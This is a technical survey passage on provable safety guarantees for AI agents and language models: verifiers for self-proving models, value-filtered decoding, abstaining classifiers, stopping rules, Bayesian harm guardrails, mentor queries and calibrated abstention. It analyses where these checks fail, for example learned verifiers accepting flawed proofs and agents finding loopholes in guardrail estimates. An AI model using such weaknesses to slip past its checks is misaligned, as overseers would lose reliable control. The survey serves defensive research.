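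The number $\sigma$ is the soundness error. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then acts as the prover. Amit and colleagues trained such models either on transcripts of successful proofs or by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the verifier accepts. They trained a transformer this way to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct.

If a system acts only on accepted answers, the chance that it acts on a wrong one is at most $\sigma$ for *every* input, because soundness holds even for the worst input and the worst prover. The model's success rate, however, is an average over inputs. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of a model's answers on a test distribution. At least $90\% - \sigma$ of its answers there are correct, but the model might fail to prove any answer to another kind of question. A user with such a question would get no answer, which makes the system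 less useful but not less safe.

Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer is rejected could generate another one. This raises the same problem as retrying behind a filter. If a model is right only once in 1,000 attempts and $\sigma = 0.01$, about 91% of the answers the verifier eventually accepts could be wrong. The remedy is to make $\sigma$ very small, for example by repeating the proof with fresh random questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes protocols in which the developer can choose a soundness error of $2^{-k}$ for any whole number $k$. With $k = 40$, the chance that a million attempts at one question produce an accepted wrong answer is less than one in a million.

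Soundness can also depend on the prover's computing power. The guarantees of interactive proofs hold even against provers with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* also covers interactive arguments, whose guarantees hold only against provers that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. An argument's bound could therefore fail if the prover can do a computation that the argument's designers assumed was infeasible.

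### Which safety properties can a program check?

A verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer and access to all the facts that the definition uses. Amit and colleagues note that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. These problems include many questions about software and machines, but not most questions about people.

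| Claim | Can a program check a proof of it? |
|---|---|
| This script changes nothing outside the project folder | yes, if the script's language has exactly defined effects |
| These access settings let no outsider read the files | yes, for a complete list of users and rules |
| The user will never need these files | no, because the answer depends on unknown facts |
| This advice will not help a burglar | no, because it depends on who reads the advice |

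No algorithm can decide for *every* possible script whether it will change a given file. A model can avoid this problem by writing a script simple enough to prove safe. The verifier then only has to check the proof, and it can reject any script submitted without one.

Checks can also cover what happens many steps later. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker, which is a program that decides whether a system has a stated property. This one can also certify its results interactively. It checks properties written in computation tree logic, a language for statements about a system's possible futures. A developer could use this language to state that at least one backup exists at every point on every possible path. Such a property rules out harmful states as well as harmful actions, but the proof applies only to the system as described. If the description omits a scheduled job that empties the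 backup folder, the backup may disappear even though the proof is valid.

A hand-written verifier can only check claims that have a formal definition, so one might use a second language model to judge the rest. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers and studies learned ones instead. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model used as a verifier may accept flawed arguments when a question is near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, answers that the paper's verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. A learned verifier's average accuracy doesn't give a soundness bound for every input.

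### Value-filtered decoding

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) apply a learned check to every token that a language model writes. They define the *value* $V$ of a partial answer as the probability that the original model would complete it safely. Their filter removes every next token that would bring the value below a threshold $c$, then rescales the probabilities of the others. They prove that among all policies that avoid the removed tokens, the filtered model stays closest to the original in KL divergence.

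They also prove a "safety floor", which means that the probability of a safe final answer is at least $c$ in every state the filtered model can reach. With $c = 0.9$, no more than 10% of answers to any prompt would be unsafe. The theorem assumes that the filter uses the true value and that at least one token always passes it.

These assumptions imply an even stronger bound, $u(s) = 0$, where $s$ is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. A finished answer has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so any threshold above zero prevents the model from finishing an unsafe answer. But a filter with exact values would have to recognise every unsafe answer perfectly, and an ordinary filter that could do this would also have a bound of zero.

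With exact values, the filter can run out of tokens only at the start of an answer. The value of a partial answer is the average value of its possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. If that average is at least $c$, at least one next token also has a value of at least $c$. So once the first token passes the filter, every later step has at least one token that passes too. However, a prompt that makes harm very likely might leave no acceptable first token. Einbinder and colleagues call it a mild assumption that an acceptable first token exists when $c$ is not too large relative to the values. The assumption is least plausible for prompts written to make the model misbehave.

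In practice, the filter uses a small neural network to estimate the value from the language model's internal activations. If the estimate were off by less than $c$ in every state, the filter would still reject every unsafe answer at its last token, because the true value there is 0. An estimate that is accurate only on average does not guarantee this. The program also draws a limited number of candidate tokens at each step, and if all of their estimated values are below the threshold, it writes the token with the highest one. The working system therefore has no proven lower bound on safety.

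With the learned estimate, the guarantee concerns a different error, which is interfering with answers that would have been safe anyway. For exact values, Einbinder and colleagues show that the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right],$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability of answering a prompt safely and the average is over prompts that led to safe answers. If $p = 0.99$ for every prompt, a threshold of 0.1 disturbs at most 0.11% of safe answers and a threshold of 0.9 at most 9.1%. For estimated values, they instead choose the threshold on a separate set of safe answers, which keeps the rate of unnecessary interventions below a chosen limit. This limit holds on average for prompts from the same distribution as that set, and it does not bound the rate of unsafe answers.

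The filter made answers safer on average. The next table compares it with the original model and with controlled decoding, which makes tokens with higher values more likely without removing the others.

| Share of answers judged harmless | Original model | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF prompts | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
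| BeaverTails prompts | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, still rated between 6.5% and 7.5% of the filtered answers as harmful, and these averages do not show whether the failures were concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. The same model supplied the safety labels for training the filter. The filter may therefore have learned to avoid only the kinds of harm that this model recognises, and the evaluation would miss the others too.

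## Can a policy keep its guarantee by stopping or asking for help?

A learner that must always act can't have a useful guarantee in states unlike any in its training data. Suppose the file agent learns by copying an expert on laptops and then moves to a server, where every context is new. Two experts could behave identically on the laptops and do opposite things on the server. The agent's training data would be the same whichever expert it copied, so with two possible actions it can't guarantee a chance of error below 1/2, as in the example of the two disks. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that even unlimited training data would not help.

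An agent that may abstain can avoid every wrong action by never acting, but then it would be useless. A good guarantee therefore requires that the agent rarely acts wrongly in the new environment and rarely abstains in the old one.

### Classifiers that abstain under any shift

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for a broad range of classifiers. Their learner receives labelled examples from a distribution $P$ and unlabelled examples from a distribution $Q$, which may differ from $P$ in any way. For a filter that sorts the file agent's commands into safe and unsafe, $P$ could be labelled commands from laptops and $Q$ unlabelled commands from the server. The learner produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. Two rates measure its performance:

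$$\text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S], \qquad \text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \text{ is wrong}].$$

The unlabelled examples are essential. If the learner fixed $S$ in advance and $S$ contained a single input that $h$ gets wrong, $Q$ could put all its probability on that input, and the error rate would be 100%. A spammer does this by finding one image that gets past a filter and sending it repeatedly. With examples from $Q$, the learner can notice the repetition. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019. Each scan of a COVID patient might look normal to it, but a large cluster of similar scans would be suspicious.

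Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains $h$ on the labelled examples. It then searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on every labelled example but disagrees on many of the unlabelled ones. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs on which the two disagree and searches again. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the unlabelled examples, not counting those already rejected.

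The proof assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the class of classifiers that Rejectron searches. The true rule agrees with $h$ on all the labelled examples, because $h$ fits them perfectly. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the accepted examples, the true rule would disagree with it on those examples, and Rejectron would have continued searching. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the unlabelled examples, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. Rejectron never rejects a labelled example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from $P$.

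With $n$ examples of each kind, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that $\text{rej}_P \le \epsilon^*$ and $\text{err}_Q \le 2\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. For $d = 10$ and 95% confidence, 100,000 examples of each kind limit rejections to 10% and errors to 20%. Limits ten times as strict take about 14 million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve much on this: the sum of the two rates can shrink only as fast as $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas ordinary learning without a shift can reach $d/n$.

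The theorem covers every $Q$, but it does not give a uniform bound, because the learner chooses $S$ after seeing examples from the particular $Q$. If the server's workload changes again, the old $S$ may accept many inputs that $h$ gets wrong, and the developer needs a new batch of unlabelled commands.

The theorem also doesn't limit how often the classifier rejects inputs from $Q$. That rate is at most $\text{rej}_P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is 1 if they have no inputs in common. If every input is at most ten times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, a 1% rejection rate on $P$ allows a rate of up to 10% on $Q$. The theorem also requires the correct labels to be the same under $P$ and $Q$, so it doesn't cover hidden facts that differ between the laptops and the server, such as whether a running program has a file open.

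### Stopping in the middle of a run

An agent needs a rule for stopping during a run, before its own mistakes take it into unfamiliar states where errors compound. Goel and colleagues propose SeqRejectron, an algorithm that learns such a rule from recordings of the same expert in two environments. The recordings from the training environment include the expert's states and actions, while those from the new environment include only the states. For a self-driving car, the first set could come from an instrumented fleet and the second from dashcam videos in another city.

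For deterministic policies, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Keep every policy in a chosen class that matches the expert's action in every training state.
2. Pick any one of them as the *base policy*.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small set of the other policies as *validators*.
4. Run the base policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

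Suppose the file agent's expert deleted temporary files on laptops, where every temporary file was old. Two rules fit the recordings: "delete everything in `tmp`" and "delete everything that nobody has opened for 30 days". The base policy follows the first rule and a validator follows the second. On the server, `tmp` contains a database that someone opened this morning. The two rules give different results for the database, so the agent stops before deleting it.

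If the expert's policy were among the validators, the agent would always stop before doing anything the expert would not do. The algorithm can't identify the expert's policy, but that policy is one of those it kept in the first step. If it used all of them as validators, the agent might stop constantly, because almost any new action would conflict with at least one policy that fits the data. The algorithm therefore needs a few validators that nearly always stop the agent at least as early as *any* policy that fits the data would.

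About $1/\rho$ validators are enough to miss no more than a share $\rho$ of the recordings. To prove this, Goel and colleagues imagine a game. A challenger picks a consistent policy at random from some distribution, and an opponent picks $K$ validators. The challenger wins on a recording if its policy disagrees with the base policy strictly earlier than every validator does. If the opponent knows the challenger's distribution, it can draw its $K$ validators from the same one. There are then $K+1$ independent draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be strictly the first to disagree. The challenger therefore wins with probability at most

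$$\frac{1}{K+1},$$

which is below $\rho$ when $K$ is $1/\rho$ rounded up. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the opponent has a good reply to every distribution, it also has a single random way of choosing validators that works against all of them, and so against the expert's unknown policy. For $\rho = 0.05$ this takes 20 validators, however long the runs are and however many states or policies there are.

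This guarantee is an average over random sets of validators, so a single set could do much worse. The algorithm therefore draws several sets and uses all their members. Each set has at least a 50% chance of missing no more than twice the average share, so with seven sets, the chance that all of them miss more than that is below 1%.

### Completeness, soundness and the amount of data

Goel and colleagues call a policy *complete* if it rarely stops in the training environment. They call it *sound* if, in the new environment, its expected cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's cost over the same steps. Let $m$ be the number of training recordings, $n$ the number from the new environment, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class, and $K$ the total number of validators. If the validators come from an exact solution of the game, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

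$$\Pr(\text{stop in training}) \le \frac{2Z}{m}, \qquad \text{extra cost} \le C_{\max}\left(\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}} + \frac{3Z}{n}\right),$$

where $Z = (K+1)\ln|\Pi| + \ln(5/\delta)$, $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a run, and $\eta$ is the share of recordings that the validators may miss.

The expression in the large brackets also bounds the chance that the agent departs from the expert's behaviour before it stops. If the expert never acts unsafely in the new environment, this also bounds the chance that a run contains any unsafe action. For a million policies, $\eta = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the algorithm uses up to 140 validators. With 100,000 recordings from each environment, the agent stops in at most 3.9% of training runs and departs from the expert in at most 22% of runs in the new environment. Reducing the 22% bound to 1% would take about 50 million recordings.

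The run length does not appear in these numbers. If a developer applied Rejectron separately at each of $T$ steps, the permitted errors would have to be $T$ times smaller at each step, and the required number of recordings would grow with $T^2$, a factor of 10,000 for runs of 100 steps. SeqRejectron avoids this factor by judging each run as a whole. However, a longer run can still increase the numbers indirectly, by raising $C_{\max}$ if every step can add to the cost, or by raising $\ln|\Pi|$ if the policy has a separate rule for each step.

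Comparing single actions doesn't work for policies that act at random, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without any one difference being large enough to justify stopping. SeqRejectron instead adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the base policy's action probabilities and a validator's, $1 - \sum_a \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}$, and stops when the total exceeds a threshold. If the base policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the validator gives them 0.6 and 0.4, each step adds about 0.005, so a threshold of 0.1 stops the run at the twentieth step.

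Random policies are also harder to learn. Limiting both the stopping rate and the extra cost to $\epsilon$ takes a number of recordings proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ for deterministic policies. Goel and colleagues prove that random policies can require at least $1/\epsilon^3$ labelled examples, even for runs of a single step, if the learner must choose its base policy from the given class. Their algorithm may need $1/\epsilon^5$. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the data needed by 100 for deterministic policies and, in the worst case, by between 1,000 and 100,000 for random ones.

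All these results assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. If the best policy in the class departs from the expert in a fraction $\Delta$ of runs, a modified algorithm has an error term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$. A mismatch in 1% of runs can therefore contribute an error of around 10%, and more data does not remove it.

Goel and colleagues also don't promise that the agent will get much done in the new environment. Their bound on how often it stops there includes the total variation distance between the expert's runs in the two environments. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of reaching a state that never occurs in training, that distance is at least 63%. An agent that stops in every run on the server would satisfy the theorem.

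Goel and colleagues tested the version for random policies on a simulated lunar lander that was trained without wind and then had to land in a crosswind. They used 30 recordings from each environment and three validators. With a suitable threshold, the lander handed control to the expert often in the wind and almost never without it. With higher thresholds, it handed over control later and less often, and its results approached those of a lander that never does. The team chose the validators with a shortcut that the theorems don't cover, because no efficient way to run the full algorithm is known for random policies.

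### A cautious estimate of harm in each context

SeqRejectron needs recordings from the new environment before the agent starts work there. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a guardrail that checks each action as the agent proposes it. The guardrail uses a list of theories about the world, each of which predicts the probability that an action causes harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which observations raise or lower by Bayes' rule. The guardrail rejects an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too high a probability of harm.

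The guardrail ranks theories by their current probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The table gives an invented example.

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm | Kept if $\alpha$ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1% | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 2% | 0.26 |
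| C | 0.04 | 30% | 0.040 |
| D | 0.01 | 90% | 0.010 |

The estimate of harm is the highest prediction among the theories kept. It is 2% for $\alpha = 0.1$, 30% for $\alpha = 0.02$ and 90% for $\alpha = 0.004$.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is never below the true chance of harm, at any time or in any context. Misleading observations can lower the true theory's probability, but the inverse of that probability never rises on average. The chance that the inverse ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. If it never grows that much, the true theory's probability stays at or above $\delta$ times its prior, which is more than $\alpha$, so the guardrail always keeps that theory.

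A guardrail that rejects every action with an estimate above 0.00001 therefore bounds the chance of harm from each accepted action at 0.00001. The confidence is state-uniform, so the bound can be added up over a run. For $\delta = 1\%$ and 1,000 steps, the chance of any harm is at most 2%. Unlike Rejectron's guarantee, this bound needs no new data when the mix of contexts changes.

The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the list contains the true theory, with a prior probability above zero. If no theory on the list includes a scheduled job that empties the temporary folder, all of them may predict that it is safe to move the only copy of a report there. Bengio and colleagues also assume exact probabilities, while a real system would have to approximate them with a neural network. They list preventing an agent from finding loopholes in that network's estimates as an open problem.

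The guardrail can also be far too cautious. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and $\delta$ is 5%, then $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005, and the guardrail in the example must take theory D's 90% into account. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent picks one of ten options up to 25 times, and a reward that is too high causes an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories with equal priors, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, and the agent rarely died but earned little. Raising $\alpha$ close to 1 let most actions through, and the agent often died.

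One version of the theorem assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses a single theory, the one with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's prediction is at least the true chance of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover an agent that learns from its own changing behaviour, because those observations aren't independent.

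### Asking a mentor

An agent that rejects an action can ask someone what to do instead. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. In each round, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of surviving all rounds. Ordinary learning methods try every behaviour and learn from the failures, but an agent can't do this if its first failure is final.

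Their first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking questions at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is clearest when the agent can't infer the right action in one state from the right action in another. Suppose each new state has two possible actions, one of them fatal. An agent that guesses in ten such states survives with probability 1/1,024, no matter how many questions the mentor answered earlier.

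Plaut and colleagues then assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online model, where examples arrive one at a time and mistakes do no lasting damage. For such classes, they give an algorithm with which the agent's shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

Learnability in this sense can be hard to satisfy. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in earlier models that allow abstention, even rules as simple as "safe between $a$ and $b$" cannot be learned when examples arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order. Their own problem is easier because the learner has a batch of unlabelled examples in advance.

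Even if agents ask for help less often over time, their questions can still overwhelm the people who answer. If the agents on a service take 10 million steps a day and ask at one step in 1,000, they send 10,000 questions a day. If the staff who act as mentors approve requests without reading them, the mentors' policy is unsafe, and the agents will approach that unsafe standard.

### Calibrated abstention and its limits

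A developer can also choose an abstention threshold from test data, as in conformal prediction. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms. The underlying policy turns camera images and an instruction into a movement. The system adds random noise to that movement to produce several candidates, and a scorer picks the best. BOKBO then predicts whether the chosen movement will be unsafe, which mainly means pressing too hard on an object, and abstains if the predicted risk is above the threshold.

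The researchers set the threshold to keep unsafe movements to at most 5% of those the robot carried out. Without abstention, 8.6% were unsafe. They repeated the procedure on many random splits of the data and then changed the test conditions.

| Test condition | Median share of executed movements that were unsafe | Splits that met the 5% limit | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
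| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Objects absent from calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different group of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

In the first three shifts, the median stayed below 5%, and the robot abstained more often than before. In the last, Singh and colleagues raised the noise level to 0.25, above the calibrated range of 0.02 to 0.20. The robot abstained *less* often, even though more of its movements were unsafe. The failure began just outside the calibrated range, with a median of 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, and the median reached 11.2% at 0.30.

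The limit is also weaker than the paper's theorem states. The theorem limits the share of executed movements that are unsafe, but the calibration rule limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot executes 78% of its decisions, a 5% limit under the calibration rule allows up to 6.4% of executed movements to be unsafe. If it executed only 10%, up to half of its movements could be unsafe. This may be one reason 14% of splits exceeded the limit even without a shift.

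The limit applies to the average, so one group can exceed it even when the average does not. With one threshold for all ten tasks, the ketchup task met the limit on only 71% of splits. Using a separate threshold for each task raised the figure for the worst task to 93%. Separate thresholds are possible here because the tasks are few and known in advance. A predictor trained without the ketchup task did much worse, and 9.4% of the movements it allowed were unsafe.

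The signal that triggers abstention matters as much as the threshold. Singh and colleagues tried disagreement among the candidate movements as the signal, which seems similar to SeqRejectron's rule. This disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise but close to zero with unsafe movements. The candidates differed because the system had added noise to them, so their disagreement measured that noise rather than what the policy had failed to learn. SeqRejectron's validators instead differ in how they extend the same training data to new states. When the candidates came from the policy's own random choices instead of added noise, disagreement was somewhat informative about safety, though less so than the trained predictor.

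### When stopping is unsafe

All these methods rely on abstention being safe. For a classifier, a rejected input does not count as an error. In the explosion game, the episode ends if the guardrail rejects every action. SeqRejectron's basic guarantee ignores any cost after the agent stops. But a driving policy that releases the steering wheel on a bend will crash the car, and if a file agent halts after moving the only copy of a report into a temporary folder, the next restart will delete the report.

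Let $a(s)$ be the probability that the agent stops in state $s$, and $h(s)$ the probability that stopping there causes harm. Stopping adds $a(s)\,h(s)$ to the risk. For example, an agent whose probability of acting unsafely is at most 0.0001 might stop with probability 0.2 in a state where stopping causes harm 5% of the time. The added risk is 0.01, a hundred times the original bound.

Goel and colleagues address part of this problem by analysing a version in which the expert takes over when the agent stops, and all later costs count. Their algorithm keeps the total cost close to what the expert would have incurred alone. Until the handover, the agent has almost always behaved as the expert would, so the expert takes over in a state it could have reached by itself. The theorem assumes that the expert acts from the next step, but a driver travelling at 30 metres per second who needs five seconds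 to look up and take the wheel covers 150 metres in that time.

Where nobody can take over at once, the agent has to stay in states from which it can stop safely. These states form an invariant set because the agent can always remain in the set by stopping. A car, for example, must always keep its braking distance clear. A file agent can stop at any step without losing data if it copies a file, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, whereas deleting the original first and restoring it from memory loses data if the agent stops in between.
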